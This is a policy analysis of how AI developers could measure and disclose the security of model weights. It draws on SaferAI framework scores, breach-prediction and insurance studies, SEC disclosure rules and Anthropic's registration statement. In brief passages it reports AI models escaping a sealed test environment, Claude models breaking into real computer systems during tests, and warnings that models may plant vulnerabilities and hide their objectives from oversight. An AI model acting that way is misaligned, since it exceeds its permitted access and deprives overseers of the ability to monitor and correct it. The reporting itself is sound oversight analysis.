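Other leading developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will manage severe risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) scored twelve of these for SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from the risk framework by Campos and colleagues, which SaferAI also produced. They scored each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, depending on how fully and firmly the developer's text addressed it. One researcher made the first assessment in each area and two others reviewed all the scores.

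Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found in the group would have scored 54%.

Several criteria concern containment, meaning the security measures that keep weights from being stolen. Some of them ask how secure the weights must be, and others ask what the company will do to secure them. Stelling and colleagues reported these results for five of the largest developers:

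- Google DeepMind scored 75% for its written security target, because it used RAND's security levels and explained its choice of each. It scored 50% on whether the target was quantitative.
- Meta also scored 75% for its target, which becomes stricter as models become more capable. At the top level, access is limited to "a small number of experts". It scored only 10% for describing its security measures.
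- OpenAI scored 10% for its target because it did not state how much containment would be enough. It scored 40% for its measures, which it described in detail for models of "High" capability but not for the more dangerous "Critical" ones.
- Microsoft scored 49% for its measures, some of which it matched to levels of model capability.
- xAI scored 0% for its measures. It had written only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

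Google DeepMind is therefore the clearest case of a company that names a security level and the capability threshold at which it applies. But its wording is softer than a commitment, since it says stronger security is "recommended" for one set of models. Only one other company of the twelve scored above zero for a quantitative security target. In their discussion of containment, Stelling and colleagues quote no target for an operational metric, such as the number of accounts that can copy the weights or the time taken to notice an intruder. Meta comes closest with "small number of experts", but doesn't give a figure.

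The scores measure what companies wrote, so a secretive company with excellent security would score badly. They also depend more on clear statements than on evidence. The Emirati company G42 received the top score for a written target, 90%, for promises such as making it "highly unlikely" that a malicious group could obtain the weights. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. Google DeepMind's 50% for its quantitative target is also generous, because nobody has established what chance of theft a RAND level implies.

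The companies' evidence was weaker than their promises. No company proved that its measures were sufficient to meet its own security target. Amazon came closest, scoring 50%, because it uses mathematical methods to verify some of its controls. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantive process for outside verification, and each scored 25%. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for tracking changes outside the company, such as attackers becoming more capable, so they would miss a rise in the threat if they relied on their frameworks.

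These scores apply to the frameworks as they stood before February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the version that Stelling and colleagues had assessed. They are a baseline for comparing later versions and may no longer describe any company's current policy.

### The case for secrecy and the case for disclosure

Publishing some figures would help attackers, so developers have a sound reason to withhold them. Suppose a company announced that its monitors raise an alarm when more than 100 gigabytes leave a cluster in a day. An intruder could then send out a 1.56-terabyte model at 90 gigabytes a day and finish in less than 18 days without triggering that alarm. A list of the six controls with caveats would similarly help an attacker choose where to begin. Anthropic cites this danger as one reason for the redactions in its roadmap. Its other reason, protecting sensitive intellectual property,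 is a weaker one for hiding a security failure.

Redaction is less effective against the most capable attackers. Anthropic shares the full roadmap with its board, its oversight trust and every full-time employee, but customers and legislators cannot read it. A foreign intelligence service may be able to read it by recruiting or hacking one employee.

Anthropic does publish some information that might help an adversary. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives the share of internal AI activity that the company's monitors examine, which ranges from all of it in one category to an inconsistent 0.02% in another. Those rates could help an employee planning to misuse an AI agent, but Anthropic published them and withheld only the specific ways to evade the monitors. It could take the same approach to weight security.

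The best argument for disclosure comes from July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment. This prompted Anthropic to begin checking its own records two days later, and it found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. None was a weight theft, but the earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from members of Congress that Rep. Casar's office published. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might have taken longer to look. In the letter, the members also complained that Anthropic had not supplied information they had requested, and they asked for a complete timeline.

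A company can also show the full text to an outsider who reports on it publicly. For its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) gave all the redacted passages to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the company's trust could request an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not done so. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's more recent work with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could check a security figure against the logs behind it, which readers of a public report cannot do.

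### Figures that developers could publish at little risk

The case for secrecy is strongest for current settings and unfixed weaknesses. It is much weaker for totals, trends and past results. A developer could publish the following without giving an attacker a place to start:

1. The percentage change, since a fixed date, in the number of people and automated accounts that can copy the weights. "Down 60% since April" identifies nobody.
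2. The number of planned security improvements completed, with a separate figure for the most serious ones, such as "31 of 40, including 9 of 12".
3. The share of exceptions to weight-security controls that staff closed by their deadline, published six months late.
4. The share of employees who work on security, using the same definition each time.
5. The date of the latest outside attempt to reach the weights, who carried it out, and the share of its findings that the company has since fixed.
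6. The share of AI-agent activity on clusters holding weights that monitors examine, with the method of selection left out.

The company should keep private its data limits, alarm levels, open exceptions and the names of sites where a control is missing. Some figures on the list could also become sensitive when they are bad. An attacker who learned that only two of 12 serious improvements were complete might act quickly. A developer could delay publishing that figure, provided it had announced the length of the delay in advance, so that it could not wait for better news.

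Publishing security figures regularly matters more than which figures a developer chooses, because a single value is hard to interpret without a history. In a June 2026 proposal for federal law, Anthropic (2026) called for developers to publish a risk report at least every six months. If developers included the same few security figures in each report and marked any change of definition, a board could compare its company's figures with earlier ones and with those of competitors.

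## Statistical studies of which security measures predicted breaches

Regular figures from AI developers would show whether a security measurement was rising or falling, but not whether it predicted theft. Testing that requires comparing measurements with later losses, and known thefts of model weights are too rare for this. Shops, banks, hospitals and similar organisations have had thousands of known breaches, and several groups have tested which measurements distinguished the victims from other organisations.

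### Forecasts made from outside the network

In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues tried to forecast breaches from what an outsider can see on the internet. They collected 258 measurements for each organisation's network. Five were signs of mismanagement, such as the share of web certificates that browsers do not trust, and one was the network's size. The rest came from blacklists of addresses that send spam, host phishing pages or scan other networks for weaknesses.

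The researchers used more than 1,000 incidents from mid-2013 to the end of 2014, drawn from three public databases, as outcomes. They trained a random forest, a method that combines the results of many decision trees, on the earlier half of the incidents and tested it on the later half. The measurements for each victim came from the two months before the month of its incident, so this was a real forecast. At one setting, the method flagged 90% of the organisations that went on to report an incident and 10% of those that did not. It worked about as well for incidents up to a year after the measurements.

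The signs of mismanagement contributed most to the forecast, although they predicted breaches poorly on their own. An untrusted certificate suggests that nobody is checking, but it rarely lets an intruder in, so a company that renewed its certificates only to improve its score would be hardly any safer.

The best predictors when used alone were summaries of how malicious traffic from a network rose and fell. The length and frequency of the bad periods counted about twice as much as their severity. Liu and colleagues took length and frequency as a sign of how quickly staff clean up infected machines. If they are right, a board would learn more from how long infections take to remove than from how many there are.

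The method is better for ranking companies than for raising alarms. The internet addresses in the study belonged to about 2.9 million networks, so a 10% false-positive rate would flag some 290,000 of them to catch about 900 of 1,000 known victims. Some of the 290,000 were probably victims too, since many companies never report a breach. The method also flagged four of the five largest breaches of 2014, but this depended on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, Home Depot just qualified and Target, which scored 0.84, just missed.

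### Security ratings and insurance claims

Several companies, including Bitsight, now sell security ratings built from similar outside measurements. The insurance broker and risk adviser Marsh McLennan matched Bitsight's data with the incidents that 12,000 organisations had reported under their cyber insurance from 2018 to 2021. The overall rating and 13 of its component scores correlated with incidents at a statistically significant level. In a sample this large, even a weak correlation can be statistically significant, so a board cannot infer from this result how much riskier a low-rated company is.

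Marsh McLennan chose the method and did not let Bitsight see the claims, which made it harder for Bitsight to fit its scores to them. Both companies still had a commercial interest in the result. Bitsight advertises it to customers, and a broker that can tell safe clients from risky ones can sell that analysis to both clients and insurers.

Outside scans cannot show who has administrator rights or whether anyone reads the alerts. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 study by the broker Marsh McLennan, matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with American claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. For each question, it divided the chance of a claim among companies that answered "no" by the chance among those that answered "yes". A ratio of 2 means that companies without the measure were twice as likely to report an incident.

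| What the company said it did | Ratio | Companies that did it |
|---|---|---|
| Used tools that enforce secure settings and restore them (hardening) | 5.58 | 96% |
| Managed administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Had a security centre with alert thresholds and monitoring for unauthorised access | 2.19 | 88% |
| Aimed to patch high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
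| Tested staff with fake phishing emails at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Aimed to patch critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |

The result for hardening is the most quoted, but it is one of the least reliable because only 4% of companies lacked hardening. If the sample had 1,000 companies and 2% of those with hardening filed a claim, a ratio of 5.58 would be based on four or five claims among the 40 companies without it. Two fewer claims would lower the ratio to about 3, and two more would raise it to about 8.

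A fast patching target was associated with a smaller benefit for critical flaws than for high-severity ones, which seems odd because critical flaws are more dangerous. One explanation is that only unusually well-run companies aim to fix high-severity flaws within a week, in which case the ratio partly measures good management. The questionnaire also covered *target* times, so the study provides little evidence about companies that set a target of seven days but take 40.

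The figure of 2.92 for administrator rights comes from a question about desktop computers, where those rights determine what malware can do after an employee opens a malicious attachment. The question did not cover how many people could copy the company's most valuable files, so the figure does not support counting the people who can reach model weights.

Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, did surprisingly badly. Companies that required it for administrator accounts were slightly more likely to report an incident than those that did not (a ratio of 0.85). Requiring it for remote logins was associated with a modest benefit (1.25), and companies that required it for remote logins, administrators and sensitive data did best (1.44). Marsh McLennan concluded that partial use does not help much. Companies that expect attacks may also be quicker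 to protect their administrators. The study could not separate these explanations because it examined one measure at a time and did not adjust for company size or industry.

### The claims studies of 2025 and 2026

Marsh McLennan repeated the analysis in 2025 and got a different order. Endpoint detection and response, which is software that watches individual machines for signs of intrusion, came first, followed by logging and monitoring (Musselwhite, 2025, *Cyber incident response planning a key control in reducing cyber risk*). Hardening no longer ranked first, which is not surprising because its 2023 ratio rested on so few companies. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) also reports that companies now differ in how well they have deployed their controls rather than in whether they have them.

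Planning for incidents came fourth. Companies that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to suffer a material one, according to Musselwhite. Rehearsals cannot keep intruders out, but they may help staff stop an intrusion before it becomes expensive enough to report. Alternatively, careful companies may simply be more likely to rehearse. Even if rehearsals do help staff stop intrusions sooner, they would give an AI developer little protection if an intruder needs only a few hours to copy the weights.

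Insurers lose money when they misjudge their customers, so their results are a rough test of whether anyone can predict breaches. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups by loss ratio, the share of premiums spent on claims. Over eight years, the best-performing quarter of the groups had loss ratios averaging 29% lower than the market's. The paper attributes this partly to the controls that insurers require and the advice they give, though it acknowledges that most scholars doubt insurers reduce harm this way. Choosing safer customers would produce the same gap without improving any company's security. Either way, some insurers seem to know which companies are riskier, but loss ratios do not show which measurements they relied on.

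### A review of 18 studies

In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, Woods and Seymour (2024) brought together 18 studies (11 from industry and 7 from universities) that tested security measures against real incidents. Both authors worked for an interested party, the insurer Coalition, whose claims report was among the 18. Woods also worked at the University of Edinburgh.

The studies used different definitions and methods, so Woods and Seymour looked for measures that ranked near the top again and again. Two did:

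- **Attack surface**, meaning everything an outsider can try to break into. Hardening reduces it, as does closing network ports that nobody needs.
- **Patch cadence**, meaning how quickly staff install fixes. It was the second-best predictor of claims in data from two competing rating firms. Coalition found that customers with one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to file a claim, and those running software that its maker no longer supports were 3.69 times as likely.

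In both cases, the important factor is how well staff maintain their systems. That makes commercial bias a little less worrying, because closing ports and installing free updates are hard to sell. The bias is more of a concern for multi-factor authentication, because the finding that it cut the risk of compromise by 99% comes from Microsoft's study of its own accounts.

Researchers also tend to study what they can measure from outside an organization. Few of the 18 studies examined internal controls, so a security measure missing from the ranking may be untested rather than ineffective.

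### Why more security can go with more breaches

Studies that compare only security spending and breaches often find that companies that spend more are breached more. *STRisk* (2024), a study of breach prediction, cites work by Sen and Borle in which investment in IT security went with a higher risk of breach. Woods and Böhme, in *SoK* (2021), found the same problem across the literature, with simple statistics making both spending and installing updates look harmful. Once researchers account for how often attackers try and how much there is to attack, security measures become important in explaining who is harmed.

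The most common reason is company size. Large companies have more machines, more money to steal and more security staff. The invented figures below describe 2,000 companies over a year.

| Breached companies | Few controls | Many controls |
|---|---|---|
| Small, rarely attacked | 80 of 800 (10%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Large, often attacked | 100 of 200 (50%) | 320 of 800 (40%) |
| All companies | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 330 of 1,000 (33%) |

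The controls help both small and large companies, but in the bottom row companies with many controls have almost twice the breach rate, because most of them are large. Size can matter just as much in real data. In one study of web-hosting providers that Woods and Seymour reviewed, the number of addresses and domains explained 71% of the variation in abuse of the providers' networks. Adding dozens of security measurements explained another 3%.

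*Cyber Risk Structure*, a study by the security vendor Trend Micro, found that the pressure of attacks was a stronger signal of damage than a company's exposure, and that exposure mattered more where attacks were harsher.

Better detection also raises the number of breaches a company records. A company that buys monitoring software discovers intrusions it would previously have missed, so its record gets worse even though its security has improved. A company with no monitoring can report no breaches for a year simply because it didn't detect any.

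Finally, companies spend on security after a breach. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 102 American organisations that suffered ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with one of similar size in the same industry. In 2018 the future victims had an average of 2.43 security products and the others 2.46. By 2022 the victims had 6.51 and the others 5.11. The 2022 figures alone could wrongly suggest that having more security products makes a ransomware attack more likely. The difference in growth was statistically significant for the range of security functions the products covered, but not for the number of products. The average number of products in 2018 also did not distinguish future victims from the others, which is a reason to be cautious about using product counts as a risk indicator.

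Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (2023), tried to remove these distortions. They used an official survey of Israeli companies, which asked about 20 controls and whether the company had to handle a cyberattack in the past 12 months. In an ordinary regression that adjusted for size, industry and internet use, each additional control was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point *higher* chance of an incident.

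To separate the effect of controls from companies' reactions to attacks, Gandal and colleagues needed something that led companies to adopt controls before the attacks in question, and they chose a government security directive from June 2017. All 993 companies in the analysis knew of the directive, and 384 said they had fully implemented it. Those 384 had 15.8 controls on average, and 42% had handled an incident. The others had 14.7 controls on average, and 49% had handled an incident. That is a difference of about six percentage points per extra control. After adjusting for the companies' characteristics, the researchers estimated that each extra control lowered the chance of an incident by 4.7 percentage points.

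This is the best evidence here that security controls work, but it is not conclusive. The estimate has a p-value of 0.09, weaker than the usual standard of 0.05. It is also valid only if the companies that followed the directive differed from the others in no relevant way except their controls. Gandal and colleagues treat following the directive as a sign of vigilance, and a vigilant company probably also does things that the 20 questions didn't cover, such as reading its alerts promptly. The survey also counted attempted attacks along with successful ones, and only about a tenth of the companies that had handled an incident reported any harm.

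The lesson applies to AI developers' staffing figures. Anthropic moved product engineers to security work in 2026, which may have improved its defences but was also a response to growing exposure. A board that saw only the headcount could not tell whether defences or exposure had grown more.

### Sorting the metrics

The studies support some measurements much better than others.

| Measurement | Support | Reason |
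|---|---|---|
| Exposed services and insecure settings | Repeated | University scans and insurance claims agree |
| Speed of installing fixes | Repeated | Ranks high in several sets of claims |
| Combined outside rating | Repeated | Predicts better than most single measurements, though raters and brokers supply much of the evidence |
| Multi-factor authentication | Mixed | Strong for single accounts, weak for whole companies |
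| Monitoring and alerting | Mixed | Ranks high, but mainly in one broker's questionnaires |
| Phishing tests | Mixed | A moderate result for holding tests, none for the share of staff who pass |
| Number of controls or products | Mixed | The direction depends on the method |
| Security budget or headcount | Mixed | Often rises because of a breach or a growing threat |
| Attacks blocked | None | Combines the threat, the detector and the way of counting |
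| Training completed | None | Measures attendance |
| People who can reach sensitive files | None | Plausible, but none of these studies tested it |

Boards often see the number of attacks blocked, but this number is close to meaningless. If it doubles in a month, attackers may have become more active, staff may have installed a better filter, or the supplier may have started counting each scanned port as a separate attack. The number also leaves out the attacks that matter, which are the ones the filter missed.

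Nearly every company can reach 100% training completion by sending reminders, and a figure that is the same everywhere cannot predict which companies will be breached. According to Woods and Seymour, IBM did find that employee training was associated with lower costs once a breach had happened, but this does not show that training prevents breaches.

### Whether the results apply to weight theft

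Most of the outcomes in these studies are unlike the theft of a frontier model. In the largest database that Liu and colleagues used, 368 of the 656 incidents they classified were attacks on web applications and 16 were cyber-espionage. They left out physical theft and deliberate misuse by insiders, so their results do not cover a bribed engineer or a device planted in a server room. They also said their method was not aimed at highly targeted attacks with geopolitical motives. It did give a high score to Sony Pictures, their example of a victim of such an attack, but a single case is weak evidence.

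Insurance claims data may also miss thefts of model weights. Ransomware gangs tell their victims about the attack because they want to be paid, so the victims know they have a loss to report. A foreign intelligence agency that copies a weight file has strong reason to hide the theft, so the developer may never discover it or file a claim.

Defences also tend to work less well against attackers who have chosen a particular victim. A study of Google accounts in the same review found that device-based authentication stopped 94% of phishing attacks but 76% of targeted ones, so targeted attacks got through four times as often. Even the people behind those targeted attacks may have been much weaker than a state.

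Frontier developers also resemble one another more than ordinary companies do. A measure that separates a careless school from a careful bank may not separate Anthropic from OpenAI, since both presumably have the basic controls already. Outside ratings have another problem, because they assess the company's website and mail servers, while the weights sit on internal clusters, often in a cloud provider's data centre. Liu and colleagues ran into this problem with the city of Mansfield, Ohio. Its website ran on the hosting company Linode, so they had to score Linode's whole network instead of the city's.

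More data from AI developers would not solve the problem soon. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer without some safeguard has a 5% chance each year of having its weights stolen, and that the safeguard halves this to 2.5%. A study would need about 900 company-years with the safeguard and 900 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Ten developers would take 180 years to supply that much data. The study would also have to assume that the safeguard, the attackers and the models stayed the same throughout, and that somebody noticed every theft.

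The ratios from ordinary companies therefore cannot supply the yearly chance of theft that Campos and colleagues' if-then rule requires. If a developer cuts its patching time from 30 days to seven, Marsh McLennan's ratio of 2.19 does not justify telling its board that theft is now half as likely. The developer can say that attackers at every level of capability exploit unpatched flaws, and that each flaw is now open to them for less time. That argument rests on how the attacks work, and the studies add some evidence that the effect is large enough to show up in real losses.

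A developer could learn more by studying events that fall short of theft. It might record each time an unauthorised person or program reached a machine one step from the weights, then check whether those machines had older software or more open ports beforehand than similar machines nearby. Comparing machines within one company avoids the differences in size and industry that distort comparisons between companies. The machines would need equally good monitoring, or the best-monitored ones would again appear the least secure.

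## Company filings and board reports since the 2023 SEC disclosure rules

In July 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rules that require companies listed on American stock exchanges to disclose serious cyberattacks and describe how they manage the risk of further attacks. The rules have applied to Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet from the start, and to Anthropic since it listed its shares in November 2026. They don't require companies to measure their security, so the disclosures are more likely to reveal a theft of model weights after it has happened than to warn of one.

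### What the rules require

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for urgent news, requires a company to report each incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, as *SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules 2026 update* explains. The filing must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely material impact on the company. It can omit technical details that would hinder the response.

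The filing deadline runs from the day the company decides that the incident is material. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovery, but the rule sets no number of days. If a developer notices odd traffic on Monday 1 February, confirms three weeks later that a copy of its weights has left the network, and decides on Wednesday 24 February that the theft is material, its filing is due four business days later, on Tuesday 2 March. That is 29 days after it noticed the traffic. A company with poor logs may need longer to establish what it lost, so weak monitoring can lawfully delay disclosure.

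The US attorney general can also postpone a filing that would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days and can be extended. A filing about a foreign government's theft of a frontier model would be an obvious candidate for delay.

Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main list of disclosure requirements, requires a company to describe in its annual report how it identifies and manages cybersecurity risks, whether it uses outside assessors, which managers are responsible, and how the board oversees those risks. The SEC dropped a proposal to make companies identify directors with cybersecurity expertise. A developer can comply with Item 106 without publishing any figures on how many people can copy its weights or how long an intruder would go unnoticed.

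### Proposals to weaken the rules

In a 2025 *Joint Petition for Rulemaking*, American banking associations asked the SEC to abolish Item 1.05 and the matching requirement for foreign companies. They argued that early publicity can interfere with the response to an attack and help extortionists. In November 2023, before the four-day deadline took effect, the ransomware gang AlphV reported one of its own victims to the SEC for failing to disclose the attack. The objection is weaker when a foreign intelligence service steals model weights, because it would not want publicity, and the national security delay partly addresses the remaining concern.

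On 13 January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, announced a review of all of Regulation S-K, according to Jones Day's *SEC Chairman Atkins Signals Regulation S-K Overhaul* (2026). In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins (2026) asked for comments by 13 April on how to obtain material information without compelling companies to disclose immaterial information. BCLP's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* reports that Commissioner Mark Uyeda suggested simplifying the descriptions of policies and governance under Item 106, to avoid "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices". For weight security, that indirect pressure may be the most useful thing about Item 106, since the descriptions contain little that an outsider can check.

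Two later SEC proposals mainly concern matters other than cybersecurity. In May 2026 the SEC proposed extending the lighter disclosure requirements for small companies to about 81% of reporting companies. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Framework and Expanded Disclosure Relief* (2026) adds that every newly listed company, whatever its size, would have five years before it could enter the most demanding category. The 2023 rules already apply to small companies, so extending their existing relief would not by itself remove either cybersecurity requirement. In November, the SEC (2026) issued a proposal on executive and director pay.

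### What the filings contain

The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed the first year of incident filings in 2024. It counted 75 filings from 48 companies, and fewer than one in ten described the material impact of the incident. Timing may be part of the reason, since 78% of companies filed within eight days of discovery, when few victims know what an attack will cost them.

The number of filings is a poor measure of the number of serious attacks. Early on, several companies reported incidents under Item 1.05 that they had not found to be material. Microsoft did so in January 2024, after Russian state hackers read its executives' email. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC's corporation finance division, asked companies to report such incidents under Item 8.01, which covers voluntary disclosures. A fall in Item 1.05 filings after that date could reflect this change in reporting rather than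 fewer serious attacks.

Two academic studies, both using filings from before the 2023 rules, suggest that the wording of annual reports carries some information about later breaches. Wang, Kannan and Ulmer (2013), in *The Association Between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk Factors*, trained a decision tree on companies' descriptions of their security risks. It correctly classified about 77% of companies by whether news of a breach followed. Companies that described steps to reduce the risk were less likely to be in the breached group. Florackis, Louca and colleagues (2023), in *Cybersecurity Risk*, scored each company by how closely its risk disclosures resembled those of companies that hackers had attacked. Companies with higher scores were more likely to be attacked later.

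Neither result would help much with frontier developers. The wording of a disclosure may simply reflect a company's size, its industry or the value of its data, all of which attract attackers. The wording could also become less predictive as lawyers learn which phrases look good. A developer could describe its risk-reduction measures at length one year and copy the text into the next year's report, which would look just as reassuring even if the measures had lapsed.

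### What boards receive

Directors receive fuller security reports than investors do, but those reports are not necessarily more useful. Milică and Pearlson (2023), in *Boards Are Having the Wrong Conversations About Cybersecurity*, surveyed 600 directors. Only 47% served on boards that regularly interacted with their chief information security officer (CISO), and almost a third saw the CISO only at board presentations. Directors with so little contact have little chance to ask how a figure was produced or what the CISO left out. Milică worked for the security vendor Proofpoint, which has an interest in boards paying more attention to security.

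The *Director's Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight*, from the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) and the Internet Security Alliance, recommends that management express cyber risk in financial terms. This works reasonably well for ransomware, where a company can estimate the cost of a week without its systems, but badly for model weights, because too few thefts are known to estimate a probability and much of the damage would fall on people outside the company. A financial estimate could therefore understate how dangerous a theft would be.

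A developer's board would do better to get the operational figures themselves, with their definitions, their history and the name of whoever checked them. It should also meet the CISO without the chief executive present, because the most valuable information may be a warning without a figure. The SEC's longest dispute over cybersecurity disclosure was about such warnings.

### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

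SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes software for managing computer networks. Russian intelligence hid malicious code in SolarWinds updates and used it to enter customers' systems. The attack became public in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, for fraud and internal control failures.

Much of the complaint compared what SolarWinds published with what its employees told each other. A "Security Statement" on its website described strong passwords and careful limits on access. According to the SEC, Brown warned in internal presentations in 2018 and 2019 that the company's critical assets were in a "very vulnerable state" and that access to critical systems was "inappropriate". An internal document from 2020 recorded that engineers were receiving security problems faster than they could fix them.

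Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He found that the risk warnings in the company's filings were adequate and that its press releases and blog posts were too vague to count as fraud. He also rejected the SEC's theory that the law on internal accounting controls covers cybersecurity. He let the claim about the Security Statement proceed because its descriptions of passwords and access were specific enough for internal evidence to contradict them.

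In July 2025 the parties told the court that they had agreed to a settlement in principle, and on 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the remaining claims for good. Neither SolarWinds nor Brown paid a penalty. The SEC said it was exercising its discretion and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. Because the case never went to trial, no court decided whether the Security Statement was fraudulent, and the 2024 ruling does not bind other judges.

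That ruling still gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague language. Publishing "we use industry-standard safeguards" carries less legal risk than publishing "a second employee must approve all access to model weights". Anthropic's Risk Reports contain ten statements closer to the second kind. If a developer had exempted some accounts from two-person approval, it would need to add a caveat to any specific public claim about that control. This could be one reason for some of Anthropic's redactions.

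Vague disclosures can still lead to penalties. In October 2024 the SEC settled with four companies affected by the same Russian operation. Unisys paid $4 million. According to the SEC, it had described cyberattacks to investors as a hypothetical risk when it knew of two intrusions in which hackers took gigabytes of data. The SEC also found that Mimecast had failed to disclose what kind of code the hackers had stolen. The companies neither admitted nor denied the findings.

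Shareholders sued SolarWinds' directors in Delaware for failing to supervise cybersecurity. The court dismissed the claim in 2022 because poor supervision without bad faith was not enough to make them liable. Anthropic is also a Delaware company, so its directors are unlikely to be held liable merely because security reports to the board were inadequate.

A board can derive an indicator from the SolarWinds complaint by having an independent team check each of the company's public security claims against internal records every quarter.

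| Public claim | Internal record to check | Finding the board should see |
|---|---|---|
| Two people must approve access to weights | Accounts that can bypass approval | Any account without a written, dated exception |
| All privileged logins use a hardware key | Login records | Any successful login without one |
| Monitors cover every system that holds weights | Register of weight copies and list of monitored machines | Any machine on the first list and missing from the second |
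| Outside testers assess the defences | Contracts and test reports | Any serious finding still open after its deadline |

If three of ten public claims have undisclosed exceptions, the board learns that three defences are weaker than it probably believed. Management could improve the figure by deleting claims from the website, so the board should also see how many claims management has withdrawn. The figure is a control indicator, and no study has tested whether it predicts theft. It is still useful when directors rely on the same reassuring text as the public.

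### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic filed its registration statement, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks to the business. Two of these risks relate directly to the theft of weights.

One risk is that people may join Anthropic to steal from it. The company wrote that it had been, and expected to remain, a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities". *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure employees after they join. The wording about false identities is better than the kind that got Unisys into trouble, because it acknowledges that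 attempts have already happened, but it leaves out how many there were and whether any succeeded.

The number of impostors recruiters reject would be as ambiguous as the number of blocked attacks. A board would learn more from the number who were hired and discovered later, especially if it also knew how long each worked there and what each could access. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets staff strictly, controls access and monitors for insider risk. The newspaper reported that the company had recruited from the US intelligence community for roles that monitor its own employees. Constantin gives no measurements of how well any of this works.

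The other risk comes from Anthropic's own models, which write a large and growing share of its code. According to Nolan, the company warned that misaligned behaviour by these models could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems" and that the company could lose sight of parts of its own operations. It also expects that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because they have become better at concealing their objectives. A board given alignment scores as evidence that AI agents can safely work near the weights should therefore ask how reliable those scores still are.

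A registration statement does not have to include the Item 106 disclosures, so investors in the November offering bought their shares before Anthropic had to publish any. If Anthropic's financial year ends in December, its first annual report is due around the end of March 2027. That report will have to describe how the board learns about cybersecurity risks and which committee, if any, oversees them.

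Shareholders who dislike what Anthropic discloses will have few ways to change its practices. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board. The founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Public investors can put some pressure on management by selling their shares, but they cannot outvote the founders and the trust. The directors and trustees are therefore best placed to act on a bad security figure, and the trust is meant to include people with national security expertise. Trustees would need to receive the figures directly to judge whether the directors had responded properly.

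### Would a theft of weights be material?

If a thief copies the complete weights of a developer's best model but takes no customer data, the developer still has the model and its service keeps running. Item 1.05 requires the developer to disclose the theft only if it is material.

The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court added that a company should weigh the probability of an uncertain event against its magnitude. The SEC told companies in 2023 to consider harm to reputation, customer relationships and competitiveness as well as financial losses.

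A hypothetical developer with $60 billion in annual revenue might lose 10% of its sales for six months, or $3 billion, if a rival sold cheap access to its stolen model. If the chance of this is one in five, the expected loss is $600 million, or 1% of annual revenue. If an intelligence agency stole the model and used it in secret, lost sales might be close to zero. On these invented figures alone, a finance director could argue that the theft was immaterial, particularly if a better model was due within months.

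The wider effects of a theft, however, could matter to investors. Government customers might leave, regulators might restrict the company, and a developer whose safety policy requires a certain level of protection might have to pause training until it restored that level. Victims of an attack that used the stolen model might sue. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that insurers may not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A developer that has described its weights as a critical asset, and delayed training partly to protect them, would also struggle to argue that investors would not care about losing them.

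The closest precedent for a theft of model weights is the breach of the networking company F5. In October 2025 F5 disclosed under Item 1.05 that state-backed hackers had kept long-term access to its systems and taken source code and details of unfixed flaws. It had discovered the intrusion 67 days earlier, but the Justice Department had authorised it to delay disclosure. F5 reported no material effect on its operations and found that the stolen files concerned only a small percentage of customers. Its shares fell by about a tenth the next day, so investors evidently thought the news important. However, source code that protects thousands of corporate networks is a different asset from a model that its developer will soon replace.

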